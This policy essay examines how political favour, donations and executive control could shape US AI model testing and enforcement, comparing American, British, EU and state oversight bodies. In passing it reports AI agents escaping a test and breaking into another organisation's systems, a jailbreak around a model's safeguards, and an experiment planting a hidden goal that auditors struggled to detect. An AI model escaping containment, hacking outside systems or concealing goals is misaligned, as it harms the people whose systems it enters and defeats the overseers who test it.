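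Wilf-Townsend concludes that the decision takes an independent AI commission "off the table". This is right about a body that issues licences, but it may be too sweeping about one that only tests and reports. Roberts cited a 1976 ruling that contrasts the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can count as helping Congress make laws. He wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. A body that tested models and reported to Congress might therefore have a head whom no president could dismiss.

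The legal status of such a body would be uncertain. If it could order a company to hand over a model, a court might decide that it was using executive power after all. Its results also could not lead automatically to a ban, because in 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the president to make spending cuts determined by the head of Congress's audit office. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join the part of the *Slaughter* opinion that discusses exceptions, and the five justices who did declined to define the limits of executive power.

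### The centre that tests and the office that can block

The US testing centre has never had the kind of protection that Slaughter lost. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement laboratory. The placement was only temporary, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), and Congress has passed no law to establish the centre. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), "under the direction of President Trump", according to NIST (2025). In 2026 it changed its name again and took the initials CAISSI, and neither its creation and placement nor its name changes needed a vote in Congress.

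ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls CAISSI "an independent division of the Commerce Department". Legally, it is a unit of NIST, whose head was also CAISSI's acting director when the report appeared in November. The White House can overrule the department's choice of director, as it did in April 2026 when it removed a new director after four days.

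The centre sees American companies' unreleased models because the companies agree to show them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, giving the centre access to their major new models before and after release. NIST describes both the agreements and the testing as voluntary, so a company that disliked a result could presumably stop taking part.

According to its web page, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is supposed to test for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and to assess Chinese models. It also has to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The same staff may therefore test an American model and defend its maker against European regulators, and a damaging report would make that defence harder.

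The Commerce Department decides what the centre may publish, and other agencies have taken over some of the testing. Budd (2026), a letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd to two White House officials, describes an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and lets the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Budd supported a role for the NSA. But he had read that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings, and asked it to allow publication "to the extent possible". The centre has continued to publish some work on methods, such as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft it opened to public comment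 in November. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI.)

*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that nobody in the government or the companies has to act on the centre's findings. The power to act belongs to another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. Its head is an under secretary whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. A 2018 statute lets the bureau require a licence to export a technology. Giving a foreign citizen access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. An order that bars all foreign nationals from using a model can therefore force a company to withdraw it from everybody, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

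The bureau can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a general standard. The 2018 statute exempts the bureau's decisions from most of the ordinary rules under which companies challenge agencies in court. No law requires the bureau to ask the centre for a test before acting or to follow the result.

### Two estimates of the gap with Britain

Transformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. According to IFP, the centre also had a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government computing. The two funding comparisons probably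 differ because Transformer counts half the loan, for a total of $15 million, while the Associated Press counts only the $10 million from Congress.

Both reports are right if the British budget is about $85 million, which is 5.7 times $15 million and 8.5 times $10 million. The higher ratio better reflects the centre's position since 30 September 2026, when the financial year and the loan period ended. The loan was also a weak foundation for an independent body, because a board of executive branch officials decides which projects the fund supports.

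The administration asked Congress for $27 million for the centre in 2027. FedScoop reports that the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill that would provide $20 million a year. The bill would also establish the centre in law, still inside NIST (House Science Committee, 2026). IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI plan, roughly what Britain seems to spend. More money would help the centre compete with AI companies for staff, although Transformer says that it already has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But money would not give the centre a right to see models or to publish what it finds.

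### Britain, the European Union and the states

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. In the US, state attorneys general, the states' chief law officers, are the main enforcers of consumer protection law outside the federal government. Several states have also made them responsible for enforcing new AI laws.

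| | US centre (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | State attorneys general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the head | Commerce Department, which the White House can overrule | Science department, under civil service rules | Commission, under EU staff rules | Voters in 43 states |
| Who sets the budget | Congress | Ministers, within the science department's budget | Commission, within the EU budget | State legislature |
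| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Legal right to test | Subpoenas during an investigation |
| Who controls the findings | NIST and the Commerce Department | Institute and science department | Commission | Attorney general |
| Who decides on publication | Commerce Department, or the NSA's director for classified tests | Institute and science department | Commission, within secrecy rules | Attorney general, though most court filings are public |
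| Statute that fixes its duties | None | None | AI Act (2024) | State constitution and laws |
| Power over companies | None | None | Fines and restrictions on models | Lawsuits and penalties |
| Money or staff | $10 million a year | About $85 million a year, judging by the two comparisons | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Varies by state; few have AI testers |

Formally, the British institute is hardly more independent than the American centre. It has no statute or regulatory powers, and it depends on companies' goodwill for access. It is also close to the prime minister, whose AI adviser, Jade Leung, is the institute's chief technology officer. Yet Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the documents they published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. Money, staff and political support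 probably explain most of the difference, and a later government could withdraw all of them. A prime minister who wanted to do an AI company a favour could also raise the matter with an adviser who helps to run the institute.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the four. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model, test the model, restrict its sale and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An independent scientific panel can alert the office to a danger, and companies can challenge fines in the EU's courts. But the Commission also negotiates trade agreements and wants a stronger European AI industry. If the United States threatened tariffs over a fine on an American company, the commissioners deciding on the fine would weigh AI safety against exports. The EU treaties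 forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, but commissioners may still consider the consequences of a fine.

State attorneys general are the most independent of the four from the White House because no president can dismiss them. That independence proved useful in the Hewlett Packard Enterprise merger case, where the states that intervened obtained the documents that the Justice Department had left out of its account. But attorneys general are still politicians. Most raise campaign money, many go on to run for governor, and a company can try to please them much as it would a president. Congress could also override state AI rules, which would leave attorneys general with less to enforce.

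### Crash tests

The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with US car testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, analyses what happens to the dummies, and shares the data with the public. It also sets national safety standards.

The head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety agency, has no more job security than the director of CAISSI. The agency is part of the Transportation Department, and the president appoints its head with the Senate's consent and can dismiss that person at any time. Its independence rests on other protections. A 1966 statute requires the government to set safety standards that carmakers must meet, and the agency can order recalls. It buys the cars it tests from dealers, so no manufacturer can refuse to take part. It also publishes a star rating for each model by name,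 so rival carmakers, insurers and journalists could notice if an official suppressed a bad one.

None of this stopped presidents from intervening. On 27 April 1971, eight days after ordering Richard Kleindienst to drop the ITT appeal, President Nixon met Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of the Ford Motor Company in the Oval Office. The two executives complained about a planned rule that would in effect require airbags. That autumn the Transportation Department gave carmakers the temporary option of installing a device that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts.

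The law proved more useful in 1981, when Ronald Reagan's administration scrapped a later version of the rule and State Farm, an insurance company, sued. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency had not given adequate reasons for scrapping it, partly because the agency's own findings showed that airbags worked. State Farm could win because a statute required the agency to promote safety and a public record showed what the agency knew. If the Commerce Department stopped testing AI models for cyberattacks, an insurer would have no statute to rely on and perhaps no published findings to cite.

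AI models are harder to test in this way, because unreleased models are not on sale and a company can change a model after the test. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network might also help an attacker, a risk that crash reports do not carry. NIST has nevertheless published comparisons of AI products by name. According to Brookings, it has tested facial recognition programs since 2017 and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different ages, sexes and races. Developers submit their programs voluntarily, so a developer that expects a poor ranking can stay out.

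## How favour at the top can reach AI testing and enforcement

In theory, a company could soften the government's treatment of its AI models without ever contacting the people who test them. The argument that this is a practical danger has four premises:

1. Companies can give a president or minister something of value through informal channels.
2. Such value sometimes changes official decisions.
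3. The executive controls what AI oversight bodies do and publish.
4. AI testing is unusually easy to bend, because it is voluntary, often secret, hard to repeat and concerns only a few companies.

Settlements, gifts and sponsorships clearly show that companies can give an executive value informally. It is less clear whether this changes decisions. South Korean courts convicted Samsung's heir of bribing Park Geun-hye, but most tallies of Trump's donors lack a comparison group. The argument holds even if the effect is only occasional, because it concerns the influence that oversight bodies are exposed to. It fails if the executive cannot control the bodies that test AI, or if the tests would remain reliable under that control.

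### Control over the American centre

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead its AI testing centre, then called CAISI. The White House removed him after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. The White House could reasonably have worried about a former employee testing the company's models. But Paul Christiano, who had once led research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, kept his post as the centre's head of AI safety, though he had left OpenAI years earlier. If Transformer is right, the administration's hostility to Anthropic helped determine who would oversee the testing of other companies' models as well.

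Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026) reports in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody gave a reason. Officials leave for many reasons, so the resignation alone is not evidence of pressure.

The White House also controlled what the centre told the public. On 5 May CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. A few days later the notice disappeared from its website. Gold writes in *'It feels like early COVID'*, a CNN report, that the White House asked for the deletion because the notice would conflict with an executive order Trump was about to sign. This is plausible, because agencies were still arguing over which of them would lead the testing. Nor did the deletion obviously favour any of the three companies, which could have publicised the agreements themselves.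 But Gold reports that the White House also told the centre to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies, which excluded it from the discussions that would decide its own role.

In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of individual models. Members of Congress began asking why in August, and the reports had not resumed by early November, according to ABC News. The halt applies to every company, but it helps those whose models did badly and hurts those whose models did well.

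The White House then became more directly involved with the centre's leaders. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information, describes a plan to move three senior officials of the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

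Critics fear that the White House could use this arrangement to alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's institute, which is close to the prime minister and better funded, gives this hope some support. The White House could also have left the centre in the Commerce Department if it had wanted to sideline it.

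Nobody has shown that the White House or the Commerce Department altered a finding. This is weak reassurance while the reports stay unpublished, because outsiders would need both the testers' draft and the final version to see a change. The events of 2026 show that the executive can choose the centre's head, silence its staff, withhold its reports and change whom it answers to. The administration gave no reason for some of these decisions, and there is no evidence that a company asked for any of them.

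### Why AI tests are easy to bend

An official who wants to protect a carmaker from a bad crash test has to interfere with something the law requires and the public expects to see. When an AI test is voluntary, the official can just not ask for the model, or agree when the company wants to postpone. Neither breaks a rule, so no one can sue. The June executive order did not change this. Sharing models under the order is purely voluntary, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

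Secrecy makes a change in the rules hard to notice. In August the White House finished the framework for the voluntary tests. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had not released the document, and The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to share information about it. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, also found that many details were confidential. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* describes objections from safety advocates and from sceptics of regulation, two groups that rarely agree. According to Techdirt, the government has not disclosed its testing criteria or which models the framework covers, though it reportedly leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Small companies and outside researchers therefore have to guess at these details, and some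 people argue that the secrecy favours large companies.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a company that knows the exact test can train its model to pass. But if officials keep the threshold secret as well as the questions, they can raise it for one company and lower it for another. Lawfare, which covers national security law, raised this problem in May about a plan to use a classified benchmark from the National Security Agency (NSA) in choosing which "trusted partners" would get early access to powerful models. It warned that the plan would let officials favour some companies over others.

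Even an honest test can give the answer an official wants, because the result depends on how hard the testers try. AI models behave slightly differently each time, so a dangerous ability may appear only after many attempts:

chance of seeing the ability = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^number of attempts

In an invented example, a model can break into a certain network on 2 per cent of attempts. Testers who try ten times have an 18 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once, and testers who try a hundred times have an 87 per cent chance. A manager who cuts the testers' time from ten days to one could therefore turn a probable failure into a probable pass without making anything in the test report false.

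Outsiders cannot easily check the result, because they rarely see a model's inner workings. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its training data. A team that could only question the model failed, and most outside auditors have no more access than that.

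Only about half a dozen American companies build the most capable models, so a general policy on testing is nearly a decision about named companies. A president can know all their chief executives, including which of them gave money and which criticised him. The small number also makes favouritism hard to prove statistically. Suppose that four of five companies give to a president's projects, and that the government then punishes only the fifth. Officials who picked their target at random would hit the fifth company one time in five, so the pattern is weak evidence of favouritism. The companies may still be able to challenge unfair treatment, because they watch each other closely and can afford to sue.

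Bank supervision shares some of these features. Examiners keep their ratings of banks confidential, and a few very large banks matter most. But the law requires banks to open their books, and examiners can order them to change their conduct. The American AI centre also works confidentially with a small number of companies, but it cannot compel them to give it access or change their conduct.

A commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation adds that AI companies learn, without being asked, to anticipate what officials want, because they depend on the executive for so much else. Its main concern is that a company could please the executive by training its model to favour the people in power. This would not appear on any donor list, and the agencies that would have to detect it are part of the executive. The commentary treats this as a risk and gives no case in which it has happened.

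### The order Trump postponed

On 21 May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on powerful AI models while technology executives were travelling to the White House to watch. The order would have let companies submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Officials had negotiated the wording for weeks. Trump said that parts of the order could cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

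*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes the campaign behind the change. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down in March as Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, called the president that Thursday. Sacks had attended official briefings earlier in the week and had reportedly said he would not oppose the plan. According to *Politico*, he told Trump that voluntary vetting would in practice be a licensing system, and that a later administration could make it mandatory. *The Washington Post* reported that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build advanced models, also called to object.

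Both companies dispute the *Post*'s account. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* quotes Musk as writing that "the President only spoke to me after declining to sign", and Meta says the same of Zuckerberg. If they are right, Sacks's call is the only one of these that could have changed Trump's mind. Press reports agree that this call took place, and it reportedly surprised Trump's own staff.

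Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, with a review of up to 30 days, though some technology companies had reportedly pushed for 14. The change may not be bad for the public. Lawfare noted that a 90-day wait is a real drawback in a fast-moving race, and that the centre might struggle to review every model in time, since companies had recently released six in three months. But a shorter review leaves testers less time, and one of the agencies involved, which defends critical infrastructure, has lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

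The episode is the clearest sign in 2026 that somebody with access to the president can undo weeks of work by the agencies in a morning. It is much weaker evidence that gifts influence policy. Trump knew Sacks's long-held views on AI regulation when he appointed him, and Sacks needed no gift to become a trusted adviser. Musk and Meta had given generously to Trump's causes, but so had OpenAI's leaders, and OpenAI supported the order, as did Anthropic. Peltzman's idea of a politician balancing competing interests seems to fit better than the idea of gifts buying a policy, since the president was choosing between rich supporters who wanted different things.

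### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic wanted its contract with the Defense Department to prohibit the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, but the department refused. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that could endanger military systems. He also mentioned invoking the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. The department finalised the risk label on 3 March. Meanwhile, OpenAI signed a contract that let the armed forces use its models for "any lawful purpose".

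In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, struck down the designation (MINT Research, 2026). The government's conduct did not fit its claim that Anthropic was dangerous. On 4 March, the day after the department finalised the label, the undersecretary Emil Michael emailed Anthropic about contract wording: "I think we are very close here." In April senior White House officials were discussing "opportunities for collaboration" with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lin observed that the government had offered no evidence explaining why it would want such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk. She also found that the department had not followed the statute's safeguards. A related case is still pending, according to Gold.

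In a March message to staff that leaked, Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because "we haven't donated to Trump", while OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, had donated a lot. Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government*, thinks he was probably right. But Amodei was angry, he later apologised for the message's tone, and donations were one of several reasons he listed. The others included Anthropic's support for AI regulation, its refusal to praise Trump and its position on the contract. Anthropic had also hired several of Joe Biden's AI officials, and Amodei had reportedly once called Trump "a feudal warlord". Any of these could explain the hostility even if donations played no part.

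The designation is relevant here because an official used a security label against a company, apparently without evidence of the risk it described. Anthropic could sue because a statute limits when the department may use the label. If the government had instead raised the threshold in a secret test, Anthropic might not have known there was anything to challenge. Even with a strong case, Anthropic waited more than five months for the ruling. Fortune's *The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic was the first real test* (2026) blames Congress for leaving such questions to contract talks, which it calls "a poor substitute for true democratic governance", though perhaps better than none.

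### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the testing order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model and on Fable, a version of it for wider release. Somebody had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that kept Fable's users from Mythos's full hacking abilities. The controls forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone.

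The centre seems to have tested the model a few days before the withdrawal, and Fall was briefed on its abilities. In Transformer's account, neither mattered much to the decision, which resulted from a struggle among people close to the president, including Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Lutnick and several business leaders. Lutnick apparently had less influence than the others, though the order came from his department. Whatever the motive, the people at the top took enforcement action with little regard for the government's own experts, as the argument predicts.

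The security concern was nevertheless real. Anthropic itself had said in April that Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into another organisation's systems, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents soon afterwards. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) treats the June order and the national security memorandum that followed it on 6 June as a broader turn towards caution. An administration worried about hacking had reason to act on a jailbreak of the strongest hacking model, regardless of which company made it.

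More than 100 cybersecurity specialists signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls it had imposed over the jailbreak. They argued that the jailbreak exposed only abilities that other available models already had, and that defenders needed those abilities to find flaws in their own code. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, wrote in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority had apparently become "first and foremost taking down Anthropic".

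OpenAI is the closest comparison. In May its GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos, according to tests by OpenAI and by Britain's institute, yet the American government scrutinised the growth of its user list less closely. In June the government asked OpenAI to hold back the wide release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. The administration gave Anthropic an order, but it had first asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and Amodei refused, according to *Politico*. The government may therefore have treated the two companies differently because of how they responded.

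Anthropic's troubles ended quickly, although the company was supposedly out of favour. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with it on restoring access, and the department lifted the last controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards.

### How donors and the non-donor fared

| Company | Money from the company or its leaders | Federal treatment of its AI work in 2026 |
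|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 million from Sam Altman to the inauguration; $25 million from Brockman and his wife to the political committee MAGA Inc. | Pentagon contract; postponement of an order it supported; request to delay GPT-5.6 |
| Anthropic | None, according to Amodei | Supply chain label, later struck down; export controls for less than three weeks |
| Meta | Gifts to six of Trump's favoured projects | Postponement of an order its chief executive reportedly opposed |
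| xAI | Almost $300 million from Musk for the 2024 campaign; $5 million to MAGA Inc. in 2025 | Postponement of an order Musk reportedly opposed |

Anthropic, which gave nothing, was the only one of the four companies that faced compulsory measures. With so few companies, that could easily be chance, and Anthropic differed in many other ways. The donors' results are also mixed. Brockman has become MAGA Inc.'s largest single donor, according to Kahn, but OpenAI still lost the May order and had to delay a product.

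Many in the industry disliked the outcome. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that AI executives who had financed Trump's return now wanted formal rules and considered his improvised controls worse than anything Biden had proposed. This does not fit simple capture. It might fit rent extraction, though nobody has reported that an official asked an AI company for money in return for letting it release a model.

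Improvised control makes favour more valuable. Under a published rule, a company knows what it has to do and can sue if the government treats it differently. Without clear rules, companies may have to navigate personalities and politics as much as policy, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026). Anthropic seems to have drawn that lesson. After the contract dispute, it hired several former Trump officials and Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with good connections to Trump's circle. Such lobbying is legal and mostly disclosed, but a company that considers it necessary might reasonably wonder whether a gift would help too.

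### The Lever's case about a lost rule

In September 2026 The Lever, an investigative news outlet, linked donations from technology leaders to the withdrawal of a proposed rule that would have made AI companies report regularly on their development of powerful models. Biden's Commerce Department had proposed the rule on 11 September 2024, and the Trump administration formally withdrew it in December 2025, less than three months after the Brockmans gave their $25 million. Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) summarises the findings, including documents about a campaign by AI companies against the rule.

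The gifts listed there, all to MAGA Inc., add up to $44 million:

| Date | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Tools for Humanity, a company Altman co-founded | $5 million |
| March 2025 | Ben Horowitz and Marc Andreessen, investors in OpenAI | $9 million |
| June 2025 | Elon Musk | $5 million |
| September 2025 | Greg Brockman and his wife | $25 million |

These gifts are campaign contributions rather than informal channels, but they can create goodwill in the same way. Trump cannot run for president again, so they are harder to explain as an attempt to elect him.

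The timeline supports The Lever's reading only if it starts in September 2025. The proposed rule carried out part of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. In July 2024, two months before the department proposed the rule, the Republican platform promised to repeal that order. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, days after the gift from Tools for Humanity but before all the other gifts in the table. The rule had little chance of surviving after that. The government also updates its published agenda of planned rules only twice a year, so officials may have recorded in December a decision they had made long before.

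The Lever's documents point to a more ordinary cause. AI companies lobbied against the rule, the administration already agreed with them, and it let the proposal lapse. The companies' lobbying suggests they thought the rule could still be adopted, so a gift could have helped secure its withdrawal. But the withdrawal also relieved Anthropic of the reporting duty, and Anthropic had given nothing. Showing that the Brockmans' money mattered would require evidence that the administration was considering keeping the rule in the summer of 2025 and changed its mind in the autumn.

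## Safeguards, and which channels each one closes

When Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the committee had to report it. If they had given the money to Trump's future library, its foundation could have kept their names secret. Reformers who want to stop gifts from influencing AI policy can limit what companies and their leaders may give a president or minister, or protect the people who test AI models from a president who has received something. Limits on gifts help every agency, but donors tend to move their money to whichever channel the law leaves open. Protecting the testers helps only their agency, though it works whichever channel a donor uses.

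### Limits on gifts

*Bribery in Plain Sight*, an analysis by the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, counted at least $63 million that companies had pledged to Trump's library by the summer of 2025. All of it was pledged in the settlements with ABC, Meta, X and Paramount, so a cap on donations would have stopped none of it unless the law counted the settlement of a president's own lawsuit as a donation. The analysis also lists the proceeds of Trump-themed cookware and tableware, dinners at his Florida club for which business leaders reportedly paid millions, and a $400 million aircraft from Qatar that Trump reportedly plans to transfer to the library foundation. A cap would therefore have to cover anything of value, including goods and a share of sales.

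A cap works best where donors give large round sums. Barack Obama's inaugural committee set itself a $50,000 limit in 2009 and still raised enough for a large inauguration. Under the same limit, the roughly 140 largest donors to the 2025 inauguration could have given at most $7 million in total, instead of about $143 million.

A disclosure rule is easier to pass than a cap, but the president's fundraisers know who gave whether or not the public does. Publishing donors' names may increase the pressure on companies that have not given, since the fundraiser who called Nvidia described what others had done. Disclosure would still help outsiders compare gifts with decisions, especially if foundations had to report gifts within days.

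American law already bars some gifts from people with government business. Under a 2010 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, an investment adviser who gives more than a few hundred dollars to an official who can influence a public pension fund's choice of advisers may not collect fees from that fund for two years. The rule also counts gifts from the adviser's senior executives, and it applies without proof of a bargain. A federal appeals court upheld a matching rule for brokers in 2019.

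A similar rule could stop an AI company from receiving new federal contracts for two years after its leaders gave to a president's project. It would also help companies that would rather not give. Nvidia's managers, for example, could have told the fundraiser that the law forbade it. In November 2025, Senator Warren and Representative Robert Garcia proposed the narrower Stop Ballroom Bribery Act, which would bar donors with conflicts of interest and forbid the president to solicit gifts for the project.

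The main difficulty is the phrase "pending business". Nearly every large company has an open contract, licence or investigation, so the rule would amount to a ban on large corporate gifts to a president's projects. That may be desirable, but taxpayers would then have to pay for the projects or do without them. Donors would also cite a 2010 case about election spending, in which the Supreme Court held that gratitude and access are not corruption. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, would have to enforce the rule, though Congress could reduce that problem by letting state attorneys general or a donor's competitors sue.

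### Judges and settlements

The Tunney Act makes judges review federal antitrust settlements, and Congress could extend it to other government cases, including any future case over AI safety rules. The Hewlett Packard Enterprise ruling suggests some changes to the Act. Congress could require companies to disclose their contacts with everyone, including the Justice Department's leaders. It could also give states a right to join the case and let judges reject a settlement because the parties hid how they reached it. None of this would force the government to continue a case it wanted to drop, and review is more likely to produce a public record than a better settlement.

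Judges seldom review the settlement of an official's own lawsuit, because private parties can usually end a case by agreement. In class actions, however, a federal judge must find the settlement fair. Congress could require the same review for any suit a president brings. It could also pause such suits until the president leaves office, and stop the time limit for suing from running out in the meantime. A president with a sound claim, as Trump arguably had against ABC, might then wait four years or more while witnesses' memories faded. But a pause would remove most of the pressure on a company whose merger is under review by the president's appointees. It would not stop a president from collecting money for a lawsuit he only threatened.

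### The tobacco treaty's Article 5.3

Most of these safeguards deal with one channel each. The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a World Health Organization treaty that took effect in 2005, deals with nearly all the channels for one industry. Article 5.3 obliges the treaty's more than 180 members to protect their health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

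In 2008 the members agreed guidelines for applying the article. Under them, officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation requires it, and in public where possible. Governments should refuse partnerships with the industry, voluntary codes that replace laws, and gifts to officials or public institutions. They should ban the industry's political donations or make companies disclose them in full, and should not endorse its charitable projects. If the guidelines had existed in 1997, Tony Blair's office would have been expected to publish a record of the meeting with Bernie Ecclestone promptly, instead of reconstructing it from memory after the scandal broke.

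Compliance has been uneven. Campaign groups score governments in the Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, where a higher score means more interference. The 2023 edition covered 90 countries, with scores from 14 for Brunei to 100 for the Dominican Republic. The scores are based on public information, so a secretive government can look better than it is.

Rules against tobacco industry influence can fail in practice. The Philippines restricted officials' contacts with the industry in 2010, but an earlier law still gave the industry a seat on the committee that oversees tobacco control. Britain told its diplomats in 2013 not to help tobacco companies lobby foreign governments, but in 2015 its high commissioner in Pakistan joined a meeting at which British American Tobacco discussed planned health warnings with ministers. Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, found in 2016 that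 most of the European Commission did not routinely publish its meetings with tobacco lobbyists. She could make that finding because Article 5.3 gave her a standard to apply, which may be the article's most useful effect. None of this evidence shows how far the article has improved tobacco policy, since governments that follow it closely probably cared more about reducing smoking to begin with.

The guidelines assume that the industry's interests and public health cannot be reconciled. AI testers can't avoid AI companies in the same way, because they need the companies' engineers to explain how a model works. Governments could copy the ban on gifts and the published records of meetings, but leave out the rule against unnecessary contact.

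### Logs of who met whom

The White House published visitor logs under Obama and Biden but not under Trump. A president can stop publishing them at any time, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that the public could not obtain records of the president's visitors through freedom of information law. A statute could require publication. It would also have to cover other places where a president works, because Mark Zuckerberg's dinner with Trump in November 2024 took place at a private club. Democrats introduced such a bill, the MAR-A-LAGO Act, in 2017.

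Telephone calls are a bigger gap. No visitor log would have recorded David Sacks's call in May 2026, which preceded the postponement of the AI order. Presidents also need some confidential advice, and critics reasonably object that a complete record would discourage frank conversation. A narrower rule might require the White House to log only contacts with a company about its own licence, test or investigation. Regulators already disclose some such private contacts when they decide formal cases.

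### Protecting the testers

A company that gets past all these limits can still influence the testing body only through the president. Several bills would make that harder by giving the Commerce Department's testing centre a founding statute. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's present duties into law, and Transformer reports that it would also commission a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some legislators have considered the Energy, Defense or State departments as a new home, because the Commerce Department's purpose of promoting growth can conflict with safety. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Energy Department for a mandatory testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

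A statute stops a minister from closing the centre or changing its job, and it gives outsiders something to cite in court, as State Farm did in its lawsuit over airbags. But the president can dismiss the head of any of these departments, so a president could still interfere with the centre through whichever department it moved to. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would also let the Commerce Secretary appoint the centre's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

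Funding is hard to guarantee in advance. Transformer reports that the same draft would authorise $100 million for the centre, but an authorisation only permits Congress to spend that much later. When legislators tried to put a similar sum into the AI Security and Innovation Act, a procedural rule capped it at $20 million. Congress could instead fund the centre outside the yearly budget, as it did with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its money from the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting head, whom Trump had chosen, requested no money from the Federal Reserve. Funding outside the yearly budget therefore protects an agency from Congress better than from a hostile director.

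A right of access and a duty to publish would make more difference, because the centre's weakest points are its voluntary agreements and the Commerce Department's control of reports. Access should cover models that companies use only internally, since some of the most capable are never sold. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) suggests deciding before testing starts which results will become public ratings, which will go only to the company and which will be classified. Otherwise officials could classify an embarrassing result after reading it.

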